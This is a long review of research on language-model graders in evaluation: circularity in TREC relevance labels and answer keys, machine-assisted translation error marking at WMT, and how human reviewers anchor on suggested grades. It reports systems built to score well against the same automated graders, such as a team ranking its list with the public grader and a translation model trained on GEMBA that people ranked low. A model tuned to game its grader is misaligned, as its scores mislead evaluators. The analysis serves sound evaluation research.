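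This simulation is a worst case, because it sorts every system's results with exactly the labels used for scoring. But Umbrela is public, so any team could have done nearly the same, and one deliberately did. Clarke's team collected the top passages from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted the resulting list. The list came 5th by Umbrela's labels and 28th by human ones. Another of the team's entries used a model's grades to reorder the organisers' baseline results, which moved them from 9th to 4th place by human labels and from 7th to 3rd by Umbrela's. Grading passages with a model can thus improve results, and developers who adopt it for that reason will make the scores circular without meaning to.

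Answer keys face a similar risk, which Dietz and colleagues call "predictable secrets". A key protects an evaluation only if the systems being evaluated can't predict it. If a system uses a language model to predict which facts a good answer should contain and writes its answer around them, it will score well against a key that a similar model drafted. Editing helps only to the extent that assessors replace facts the model would have predicted.

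### Can model labels replace human ones?

Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that Umbrela's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC's. Clarke and Dietz reject this. They note that very poor systems are easy to tell apart from good ones, so including them raises the overall correlation, but researchers usually want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

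*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2025) used TREC data from 2019 to 2023 to examine pairs of systems whose scores did not differ significantly by human labels. Even with an equal number of topics, GPT-4's labels gave a significant difference for 36% to 67% of these pairs, depending on the year. A researcher relying on GPT-4 could therefore report an improvement that human labels would not confirm. But the human and machine labels covered different topics, and a real difference can fail to reach significance, so two sets of human labels would probably also have conflicted in some cases.

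Another objection is that language models favour search systems based on language models. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared such systems with artificial rankings, which they made by sorting passages by TREC's human labels and, in most cases, adding errors. On the 2019 topics, the error-free ranking scored 0.892 under human labels, and the best real system scored 0.747. Under labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the order reversed, with the error-free ranking at 0.864 and the best real system at 0.947.

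The experiment probably overstates the bias, though Balog and colleagues see the result as clear evidence of it. A ranking sorted by human labels is certain to win when the same labels score it, just as a list sorted by Umbrela does well with Umbrela's labels. Labels from a second group of people might have lowered the human-sorted ranking's score too. Balog and colleagues found no sign that Gemini preferred text that a language model had rewritten.

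The most basic objection is that a model that writes the reference becomes a ceiling on the performance of future systems. Dietz and colleagues quote Ian Soboroff of NIST making this argument. Suppose a new system finds a relevant passage by an inference that the grader can't follow. The grader marks the passage as not relevant, so the system loses credit even though it did better than the grader. The track had people edit the labels, but this didn't remove the ceiling, because the assessors never saw passages that Umbrela had marked 0.

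The two sides overlap. Soboroff co-authored Upadhyay and colleagues' study, and Nick Craswell of Microsoft worked on both that study and Dietz and colleagues' critique. The two sides disagree mainly about what the labels should be used for. Model labels seem good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones, as long as the systems don't contain the grader. The case for using them to choose among the best systems, or to recognise a new kind of system, is much weaker.

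### The 2025 and 2026 tracks

The next track dropped answer keys written from scratch, so it could not repeat the comparison between them and edited keys. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of scoring answers, all of which start from nuggets that several language models drafted. In the setting called "fully manual", assessors edit these drafts and then assign the nuggets by hand.

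Assessors assigned the edited nuggets by hand for 20 systems on 22 topics, and the published scores allow a rough comparison with automatic assignment. The systems averaged 0.25 when people assigned the edited nuggets, 0.34 when GPT-4.1 assigned the same nuggets, and 0.39 when GPT-4.1 assigned unedited ones. The year before, GPT-4o had been slightly stricter than people when assigning nuggets, so a correction for one model's strictness may not suit a later one.

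The order of the systems changed less than their scores. Compared with the ranking from the "fully manual" setting, letting GPT-4.1 assign the edited nuggets reversed 14 of the 190 pairs of systems, and using the unedited nuggets reversed 19. Editing the key therefore made little difference to the ranking. The drafts may have been good already, or the assessors may have kept too much of them. Finding out which would require keys written from scratch.

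Machine drafts also shaped the human relevance labels in 2025. Topics were now several sentences long, and a passage's grade depended on how many of the topic's subtopics it covered. GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it drafted the lists of subtopics, people edited them, and both the assessors and the automated graders used the edited lists. Even so, the assessors and automated graders agreed poorly on individual passages. In a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic labels, and the best of these matched the assessors' labels only 30% to 34% of the time.

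Overall rankings again agreed much better. The same ten search systems made the top ten under both the organisers' automatic labels and the human labels, with the same two in first and second place. But within the top ten, the two rankings disagreed on the order of 11 of the 45 pairs (24%), the same share that Clarke and Dietz found among the top 20 in 2024. Some of the differences were tiny, so a few of these reversals may mean nothing.

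The track ran again in 2026, but its organisers don't appear to have published results yet. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), a paper from one participant, lists "ensemble judging" in its title as part of its system. If that means grading passages with several language models, a grader built on similar models would be scoring a system that had already used similar judgements.

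## Can machine suggestions make human scoring better?

The strongest case for showing people a machine's judgments comes from translation. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year and needs professionals to judge their output, which is expensive. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether a language model could do part of this work without making the results worse.

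In error span annotation, an annotator highlights each error in a translated passage, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). In the assisted version, a program called GEMBA, which prompts GPT-4 to list errors, supplies the first highlights. A professional translator deletes, changes or adds highlights and then scores the passage without a suggested score from the machine. GEMBA tends to highlight too much, because people can delete a wrong mark faster than they can search a whole passage for a missed error.

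The material was 207 English passages, averaging 18 words, each with 13 German translations. A person wrote one translation of each passage and machines produced the rest. Twenty-one translators evaluated them with GEMBA's marks, and Zouhar and colleagues compared the results with an earlier unassisted evaluation of the same material.

### What improved

The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, so most of the drop in time per error comes from the larger number of marks, many of which GEMBA supplied. A project that only needs scores would save about 10% of annotation time. Zouhar and colleagues found that skipping passages where GEMBA marked nothing would save more, cutting the budget by up to 24% and changing the order of only one pair of systems.

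Annotators also agreed more. The rank correlation between two people's scores rose from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between one person's scores and their own scores two months later rose from 0.222 to 0.486. But as with the two nurses, this agreement may come from seeing the same marks.

With assistance, a ranking of systems based on a few passages was more likely to match the ranking based on all of them. With 40 passages, the two rankings agreed on 92.4% of comparisons when annotators had assistance and 90.3% when they didn't. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that 2,000 assisted annotations are worth about 2,500 unassisted ones. However, GEMBA's marks alone gave 93.1%, so this measure can't show whether the assisted scores came closer to the truth or only closer to GEMBA's.

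Better evidence comes from a comparison with experts who had judged the same translations for WMT without seeing GEMBA's marks. On single passages, the assisted scores had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.24 for the unassisted ones. The two methods matched the experts' ranking of whole systems about equally well. GEMBA's marks therefore seem to have improved the scores slightly, with no sign of damage to the ranking.

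### Were the extra marks real errors?

The number of marked errors more than tripled, from 0.45 to 1.63 per passage, which is close to GEMBA's 1.51. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) describes this as an increase in error recall, but anchoring would also raise the number of marks.

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ran the unassisted method with two groups and compared the results with the WMT experts' marks. Their figures help to separate the two explanations.

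| Who marked the errors | Errors per passage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bilingual annotators, unassisted | 0.45 | 81.8 |
| 10 translators, unassisted | 1.00 | 84.5 |
| Translators with GEMBA's marks | 1.63 | 76.7 |
| GEMBA alone | 1.51 | |
| WMT experts, unassisted | 3.37 | |

The experts found far more errors than either unassisted group, so many of GEMBA's extra marks were probably justified. But groups differ greatly in what they count as an error. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated the experts' more detailed method with other experienced professionals, those annotators marked only 0.53 errors per passage. The second unassisted group had already reached 1.00, so part of the rise from 0.45 may come from the change of annotators.

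GEMBA still clearly shaped the final marks. The published breakdown of edits implies that translators deleted roughly a fifth of its suggestions and that about three quarters of the marks in the final labels came from GEMBA.

The average score also fell, from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that this happened because the highlights drew attention to errors in the translations. Automation bias could help explain the stability of the scores, since the translators chose each number after looking at the machine's list of faults. Zouhar and colleagues argue that it can't, because people alone assign the scores. Nobody knows which average is closer to the truth, but comparing a system scored with assistance one year to a system scored without it the next would be a mistake.

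### Did translators accept the marks blindly?

Translators edited about as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not defer to GEMBA more with practice. They could still have relied on it too much from the start.

For a stricter check, Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with unmarked nonsense, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Translators who saw GEMBA's other marks highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted annotators. Someone who only reviewed the existing highlights would have missed it, so the translators were evidently reading the rest of the text.

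The scores show the opposite pattern. Assisted translators scored the damaged version below the intact one in 76% of cases, while unassisted annotators did so in 86%. This result matters more for the ranking, which depends on the scores. Nonsense is also easy to notice, so the check is weak evidence of how often translators overlook a fluent mistranslation that GEMBA missed.

When GEMBA marked nothing in a passage, translators also marked nothing 88% of the time. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that GEMBA misses few errors, but it could also mean that translators trusted GEMBA when it marked nothing. Translators accepted 84% of GEMBA's marks in documents just before a damaged passage and 73% in documents just after one. This drop shows that they noticed the machine's failure, and it suggests that acceptance depends partly on the reviewer's current opinion of the machine and not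 only on whether each mark is right.

Unlike these checks, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people delete false marks. Professional translators revised marks made by themselves, a colleague or a machine, without knowing which. The researchers added false "major" error marks to words that none of three earlier annotators had marked. On average, translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25% in English–German ones. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few people accepted far more than the rest, including one who kept 79%.

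Riley and colleagues also provide the best evidence that suggestions can improve human labels. Their standard was a set of marks that people had made and then revised without a machine. In every comparison but one, which was a tie, translators who started from a machine's marks came closer to this standard than translators who started from scratch. They also worked 12% faster for Chinese–English and 2% faster for English–German.

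When these translators revised a program's marks, they added about two new marks for each one they had received, so the machine's total did not limit them. Working from scratch, they had found 2.7 times as many errors as the study's two programs, one of which was GEMBA. GEMBA therefore found far fewer errors than these translators and far more than the other group of people, and its marks seem to have helped both groups.

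### Good enough to compare systems, but not to test the grader

An improvement in accuracy doesn't make the labels independent of GEMBA. Whether this matters depends on what they are for.

Suppose people working alone would give translation systems A and B average scores of 82 and 78, while GEMBA's marks point to 72 and 68. If the marks move people halfway, they give 77 and 73. Both scores fall by 5 points, but A still leads by 4. With w as the weight people give to the machine,

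measured lead = (1 − w) × lead according to people alone + w × lead according to the machine.

If the machine's suggestions lower both translation systems' scores by the same amount, the difference between the scores doesn't change. Assisted labels can therefore be used to compare the systems, as long as nothing biases the machine toward one of them.

The bias does not cancel out when the same labels are used to test GEMBA. If the unaided scores are correct, GEMBA's are 10 points too low, but they differ from the assisted scores by only 5. In general,

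measured error of the grader = (1 − w) × its real error.

A rival grader that made no errors would also appear to be off by 5 points, for the same reason that grader R lost its lead over grader G.

The distortion could be even larger for the error marks. If translators keep about 1.2 of GEMBA's 1.51 marks per passage and end up with 1.63, GEMBA's F1 score against the corrected marks is 2 × 1.2 / (1.51 + 1.63), or about 0.76. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* reports that at WMT in 2025, the best automated graders scored only 0.09 to 0.13 against human marks, while human annotators scored 0.47. The comparison is rough because that test covered other texts and languages and counted matching characters instead of whole marks. But the gap is large enough that a grader tested on its own corrected marks could look better than a human annotator when it is much worse.

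Zouhar and colleagues therefore urge people not to use their method if the labels will also be used to evaluate automatic metrics (programs that score translations).

They also warn that the method favours translation systems built on the same language model as the grader. Suppose system A runs on GPT-4 and GEMBA marks it leniently, so that the marks imply scores of 76 for A and 68 for the other system. The assisted scores become 79 and 73, and A's lead grows from 4 points to 6. In the experiment, the assisted scores and GEMBA both ranked a system that used GPT-4 first, whereas the WMT experts put the human translation first. This doesn't prove favouritism, because GPT-4 may have translated well, and annotators who worked without GEMBA's marks in another WMT evaluation also placed the human translation below the top group.

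Zouhar and colleagues suggest taking the marks from two different language models. This would probably weaken the advantage of any one model, but errors that both models make could still bias the comparison, as they did with the two parsers.

### Does seeing a human translation bias scores too?

Evaluators can also anchor on a human-written answer. In many translation evaluations, they have compared a machine's output with a human reference translation instead of the original text. This lets people who know only one of the languages take part, but they may mark down a good translation because its wording differs from the reference.

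Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had 25 people score the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a scale from 1 to 5. Five people saw the Chinese original. The other 20 were in four groups of five, and each group saw a different professional translation as its reference. The average score ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 depending on the reference. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" and between 2.0 and 2.8 in the others. Fomicheva and Specia chose sentences for which similarity to the references varied most, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary text.

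People who shared a reference also agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.197) than people with different references did (0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biases evaluators.

In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) found mistakes in the statistics. After they corrected the confidence intervals for the two kappas, the intervals overlapped. They also pointed out that average scores from people with the same reference differed by as much as 0.97, more than the 0.76 difference between groups.

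The correction to the kappas is convincing, but the second argument compares individual people's averages with averages over five people, and the group averages should vary much less. Given how much people within each group differed, the four group averages would typically span about 0.3 points if the reference made no difference. They actually span 0.76, which suggests that the reference did affect the scores, provided the groups were otherwise alike.

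Ma and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which crowd workers scored each machine translation twice, once against an ordinary reference and once against a professional's corrected version of that same translation. The corrected version should differ from the machine's output only where the output was wrong, so a good translation with unusual wording should score well against it. If the ordinary reference had biased the scores, such translations would have scored much lower against it. Almost none did, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.885 for Chinese–English and 0.854 for English–Spanish.

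This is good evidence against a strong bias toward translations that resemble the reference. By comparison, BLEU, which rewards shared wording, had correlations of only 0.399 and 0.588 with the scores against the corrected versions. But a correlation wouldn't change if a reference lowered everyone's scores by the same amount. And because the corrected versions were edited machine drafts, any error the editor missed would have counted as correct.

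The two studies are compatible if a reference mainly shifts the general level of scores. That would do little harm to a comparison of systems, just as GEMBA's harshness cancels out when it applies equally to every system. *REBEAL* misreports the dispute by citing Ma and colleagues as having extended the finding of bias, although they concluded there was no significant evidence for it.

Even a modest bias could matter when people compare machines with human translators. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examines claims from WMT's 2019 evaluation that machines had matched human translators. For German–English, evaluators judged every translation against a human reference. The reference couldn't be judged against itself, so the machine translations were compared with a second human translation, which may have received lower scores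 merely because it differed from the reference.

### What the annual evaluations do now

WMT has not made machine-marked errors its standard method. In 2025, annotators marked the errors and gave the scores for most languages, apparently without machine suggestions (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers then reused these labels to test automated graders, a purpose for which assisted labels would have been unsuitable (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

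Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but people scoring independently often ranked it lower. In Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Its developers had trained it to score well with two automated graders, including a version of GEMBA, and the automatic ranking also used GEMBA. If the annotators had started from GEMBA's marks, their results might have been closer to the automatic ones.

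WMT has since turned to a different way of saving time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators judged several translations of the same text side by side, with no machine marks. Showing three at once instead of one cut the time per passage by 31%, from 78 to 54 seconds, and the average difference between two people's scores fell from 20 points to 17. But annotators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and may have missed some real ones.

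The neighbouring translations can act as anchors. A translation scored slightly lower when a better one was on the same screen. But the researchers varied which translations appeared together, so the effect was spread across systems and barely changed the ranking. More importantly for testing graders, no grader's output influences the labels.

WMT (2026) planned to use contrastive human evaluation for all systems in that year's comparison, and the correct error marks for testing graders come from the same annotations. The reference translations are less independent because, according to WMT, any references for 2026 are machine output that people have edited or that an automatic process has selected and reviewed. As with other edited references, a grader that relies on them could favour the systems that produced the original drafts.

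## Which reviewers and which review tasks catch the machine's errors?

In the translation experiments, reviewers caught most of the nonsense that GEMBA had left unmarked but kept some false error marks. How many errors a reviewer catches evidently depends on the person, the task and the type of error.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied all three in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 crowd workers in the United States to check figures against companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a claim, such as that the company's Scope 3 emissions (indirect ones, such as those from business travel) were 533 in 2020 "according to the AI". Participants marked the claim as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables, and experts had already determined the right values.

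Everyone checked ten tables. The results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. The experiment varied three things at random:

- whether participants who rejected a figure also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus

About 44% of the participants had also answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier.

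Beck's doctoral thesis, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes an earlier analysis of the same data with a full table of regression coefficients. The table below converts these coefficients roughly into percentage points. The conversion assumes that participants missed a third of the wrong figures and rejected a third of the correct ones, which fits the published accuracy rates.

| Comparison | Wrong figures missed | Correct figures rejected |
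|---|---|---|
| Had to enter the right value, or not | +5 points | −7 points |
| Could earn a bonus, or not | less than 1 point | less than 1 point |
| First three figures wrong, or correct | less than 1 point | less than 1 point |
| More favourable to AI than the median, or less | +7 points | −3 points |
| Slowest quarter of participants, or fastest | −14 points | +4 points |

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

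Participants who had to replace each figure they rejected made fewer rejections, whether the figures were right or wrong. Accepting a figure took one click, while rejecting it meant finding another in the table and typing it in. Beck and colleagues had predicted this effect from survey research, where people learn to avoid answers that lead to further questions.

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 55% chance that a figure is wrong. If rejecting it takes one click, the participant will reject it. If rejecting it takes another half minute, the participant may accept it, because the extra work only slightly improves the chance of being right. Out of 100 such figures, the participant would now accept 55 errors but also stop rejecting 45 correct figures, so accuracy would hardly change.

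The results roughly fit this pattern. By the same rough conversion, every 100 participants who had to enter a value missed about 19 more errors and made about 22 fewer wrongful rejections than those who did not. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68%, against 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for time spent and other characteristics. Some participants may also have looked for a better figure, failed to find one and sensibly withdrawn their objection. This would explain the fall in wrongful rejections better than the rise in missed errors.

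For anyone testing a grader, the change in rejections matters more than the change in accuracy. The share of figures that participants accepted rose by about 6 percentage points when they had to correct the ones they rejected. A developer who treats the acceptance rate as the grader's accuracy could therefore raise the measured accuracy by adding a required correction box to the form.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones. Another option is to make accepting an answer take work, as correcting one does. Berzak and colleagues did this by having reviewers delete a mark beside every word they approved, but the reviewers were still biased toward the parser's output.

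In ordinary marking, accepting the machine's score is usually much easier than correcting it. *PyEvalAI* (2025) describes a system that marks programming exercises and writes feedback on them. Human tutors checked 277 of its results and left the score unchanged on 182 (65.7%), which the paper treats as evidence of accuracy. On 71 solutions, the tutors changed both the score and the feedback. Changing a score may often have meant rewriting the feedback too, so some of the 182 unchanged scores may be errors that tutors didn't think were worth correcting. To find out how many, tutors would have to mark the same solutions without seeing the system's scores.

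### Bonuses and early mistakes

The bonus made almost no difference, but it was a weak test of incentives. It added £0.75 to a fee of £1.95, and only one participant in ten could win it, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person. Still, incentives also had little or no effect in the metastudy of anchoring. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have been doing their best. A bonus also can't help reviewers who don't know the rule that makes a figure wrong.

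It is more surprising that three wrong figures in a row at the start did not make participants more suspicious. Zouhar and colleagues' translators, by contrast, accepted fewer of GEMBA's marks just after it had failed to mark a piece of nonsense. The results may differ because anyone who read that passage would have noticed the failure. Beck and colleagues' participants received no feedback, so an early error could lower their opinion of the AI only if they noticed it themselves. The translators' drop also covers only the documents right after the failure, whereas Beck and colleagues averaged over the next seven tables. Reviewers might become more careful for a few minutes and then relax.

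### Sceptics and people in a hurry

People with a more favourable view of AI missed more of its errors. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, in the final version of their paper, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026.

The results in the thesis are less clear. The fastest and slowest quarters of participants differ about twice as much as participants above and below the median attitude. Nearly all of that difference is between the fastest quarter and everyone else, so taking some care seems to matter more than taking as long as possible. Some ethnic groups also differ more than the two attitude groups do. The later analysis divides participants into four attitude groups instead of two, which may reveal a stronger effect at the extremes. But attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have caught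 more errors for some other reason.

Sceptics also rejected more correct figures. This did little harm in the experiment, where more than half of the figures were wrong, but it could do more with an accurate grader. Suppose a grader gives 1,000 marks and 50 are wrong. If the differences in the table carried over, a sceptical reviewer would catch about 4 more errors than an enthusiast but wrongly reject about 25 more correct marks. Choosing sceptics would then make the labels less accurate overall.

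Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views of AI, so a project that doesn't ask reviewers about their attitudes should probably expect them to perform the same way.

### Errors that look right

The kind of error affected detection more than anything the experiment varied. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. When they had to understand the definitions to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31%, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

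The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much of this is anchoring. Participants who had to find the figures themselves might have broken the same rule just as often. Either way, reviewers catch more of the slips than of the conceptual errors. If a grader makes 50 errors of each kind and reviewers catch them at these rates, they will find 41 slips and 16 conceptual errors. Conceptual errors would then be half of the grader's errors but only 28% of those the reviewers found, so a developer who uses the corrections to decide what to fix will underestimate how common conceptual errors are.

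A model's confidence can also make an error look right. *CHiLLER* (2026), which describes a system for marking short answers, points out that language models can give wrong grades with high confidence and that these are difficult to spot.

Expert reviewers should do better on conceptual errors because they know the rules, but an experiment with teachers showed that a reviewer who knows the right answer may still not give it.

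### Teachers who see a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject. The work had five parts, and a list stated which were right and which were wrong. The teachers also saw a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human colleague.

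The suggested grade was always wrong. It was too harsh for teachers who saw work with four of the five parts right, where the fair grade was 8, and too lenient for those who saw work with only one part right, where the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade. Goulas and colleagues preregistered the design and randomly assigned each teacher to one of the four versions.

They report how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade, not how many teachers detected the error. The last column below shows this distance divided by the original error of 3 points.

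| Suggested grade | Supposed source | Average distance from the fair grade | Share of the error that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
| 5 instead of 8 | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| 5 instead of 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| 5 instead of 2 | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

The detection rate can't be calculated from these averages, because they could arise if some teachers kept the 5 and the rest gave the fair grade, or if every teacher moved about halfway from the 5 to the fair grade. Only in the first case would the last column be the share who missed or ignored the error.

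About half of the error remained, even though it was easy to see. Beck and colleagues' participants could only accept or reject a figure, whereas a teacher who thinks an 8 is right can compromise on 6 or 7. Some teachers may also have disagreed with the grade treated as fair. The teachers had given a sample exercise an average grade of about 6.6 before the experiment, so many may be reluctant to give anyone a 2. This could explain why more of the error remained when the suggestion was too lenient, whoever had supposedly made it.

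A group that saw no suggested grade would make it possible to distinguish reluctance from anchoring, and two registered experiments include such a group. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* compares grading without AI, with a suggested grade, and with both a suggested grade and an explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) compares grading without AI, with trained AI support, and with untrained AI support.

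### What the AI label changed

Teachers corrected less of the harsh grading error when they thought an AI had made it. The widely quoted figure, a 22% larger distance from the fair grade, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between teachers. The estimated effect is 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The unadjusted difference between the averages is 0.20 points, or 14%.

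The label made no significant difference for the lenient error. The estimated effect is −0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes the effect found for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two cases in a combined analysis, but the separate estimates are too imprecise to establish one. The finding that teachers defer specifically to harsh AI grades therefore needs replication.

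In both cases, the label seems to have mattered much less than the suggestion itself. Teachers left nearly half of the harsh error in place even when it came from a colleague, and the AI label added only 7 to 10 percentage points. This fits the experiment with vaccine quotes, where people rated suggestions similarly whether or not the heading mentioned AI. Hiding the source from reviewers would probably remove only a small part of the problem.

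Goulas et al. think a harsh grade from an AI is more persuasive because harshness makes a grader seem competent, and they attribute most of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. But the teachers rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's in both cases, so it is hard to see how a belief in the AI's superior ability could explain the result. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so their choice may have influenced the ratings rather than the reverse.

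The label had its clearest effect among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, with estimates of 0.44 to 0.53 points for these groups. Some of the differences between groups may be due to chance, but the results give no reason to expect highly educated or technically confident reviewers to be more vigilant. Experts don't always defer to machines, though. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists give an AI's predictions too little weight.

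Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptics catch more errors can hold alongside the teachers' results, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, all of whom believed the figures came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues compared an AI label with a human one, averaging over teachers of every opinion. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, quotes Megalokonomou as saying that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", which seems to contradict Beck and colleagues. But teachers as a group can distrust AI and still defer to its harsh grades, while the most distrustful among them correct the most. The results for lenient grades support this reading, since teachers who thought less of the grader corrected more of its error.

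### Misses that lean one way

Missed errors distort a pass rate more when most of them go in the same direction. Suppose reviewers miss 40 of a grader's errors in 1,000 pass or fail marks. If each is equally likely to be a wrong pass or a wrong fail, they mostly cancel out, and the pass rate will typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points. With 400 missed errors in 10,000 marks, it will typically be off by only about 0.2 points. But if three quarters of the missed errors are wrong passes, the pass rate will be 2 points too high on average, however many marks there are.

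Review can even increase the bias in a grader's pass rate while reducing the number of wrong verdicts. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that analyse data, people graded 450 answers without seeing the automated grader's verdicts, half of which were passes and half fails. By the human labels, the grader had passed 22 wrong answers and failed 9 right ones, so its pass rate on this sample was 13/450, or 2.9 points, too high. If reviewers who could see the verdicts had corrected all 9 wrong fails and none of the wrong passes, the number of errors would have fallen from 31 to 22, but the pass rate would have been 4.9 points too high.

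Random errors can also bias pass rates. If 10% of marks flip at random and a system's true pass rate is 90%, 9% of its outputs become wrong fails and only 1% become wrong passes, so its measured pass rate falls to 82%. A system with a true pass rate of 50% stays at 50%, so random errors make the better system's lead look smaller.

Graders who score on a scale can differ greatly in how far their errors lean toward harshness or leniency. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares seven current models with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects marked out of 100. All seven models were harsher than the assistants on average. Some of the differences may arise because the models used a slightly different rubric and had no report on whether the students' code ran.

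| Grader | Average size of the difference | Average difference | Correlation with the assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 | 41.4 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 | −6.3 | 0.46 |

For GPT-6 Sol, the first two figures are the same size, so it essentially never gave a project a higher mark than the assistant did. Haiku 4.5's differences went both ways and partly cancelled out. If reviewers left half of each difference in place, as the Greek teachers roughly did, the average mark would be about 24 points too low with GPT-6 Sol and 3 points too low with Haiku 4.5. Marking more projects would not reduce either error. Yet GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 agreed better with the assistants about which projects were good. Consistently low marking does little harm to a ranking but could fail most of a class.

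Errors can also pull grades toward the middle of the scale. A team led by the University of Cambridge had leading models grade hundreds of undergraduate essays (*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, 2026). The models matched the human degree class only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst work. The suggested grade of 5 in the Greek experiment was a similar error, too low for good work and too high for poor work. The fair grades were 6 points apart. If the teachers' remaining errors were all toward the suggested grade, those who thought it came from an AI gave averages of about 6.4 and 3.8, only 2.6 points apart. Reviewers who correct half of such errors will still underestimate how much better one system is than another.

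Reviewers can pass on a machine's bias even if they don't share it. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. They showed little bias without AI suggestions, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90% of the time.

The choice of which grades to review can also bias the remaining errors in one direction. *CHiLLER* notes that some systems send teachers only the grades that students dispute. Students have much more reason to dispute a grade that is too low than one that is too high, so even if teachers correct every error they see, most of the grades that are too high will never reach them.

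## Do language-model graders anchor on earlier scores?

An automated grader can receive an anchor as well as supply one, because its prompt often contains more than the answer it is grading. In a revision loop, a model revises any draft that scores below the pass mark, and the grader may see the old score when it grades the new draft. In a pipeline, a cheap classifier may label every item before a stronger model checks it. If the software passes on the whole database record, the stronger model also gets the classifier's label and any human reviewer's mark stored in the record. Often nobody has decided to give the grader this information.

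### An old score on a revised draft

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how an earlier score affects a later one. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight other models scored the texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In the second, it also described the text as a revision. In the third, it also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4. The texts were the same in all three conditions, so a grader unaffected by the added information would give the same average score in each.

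The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Grader | Change in average score | Change in share of texts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
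| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

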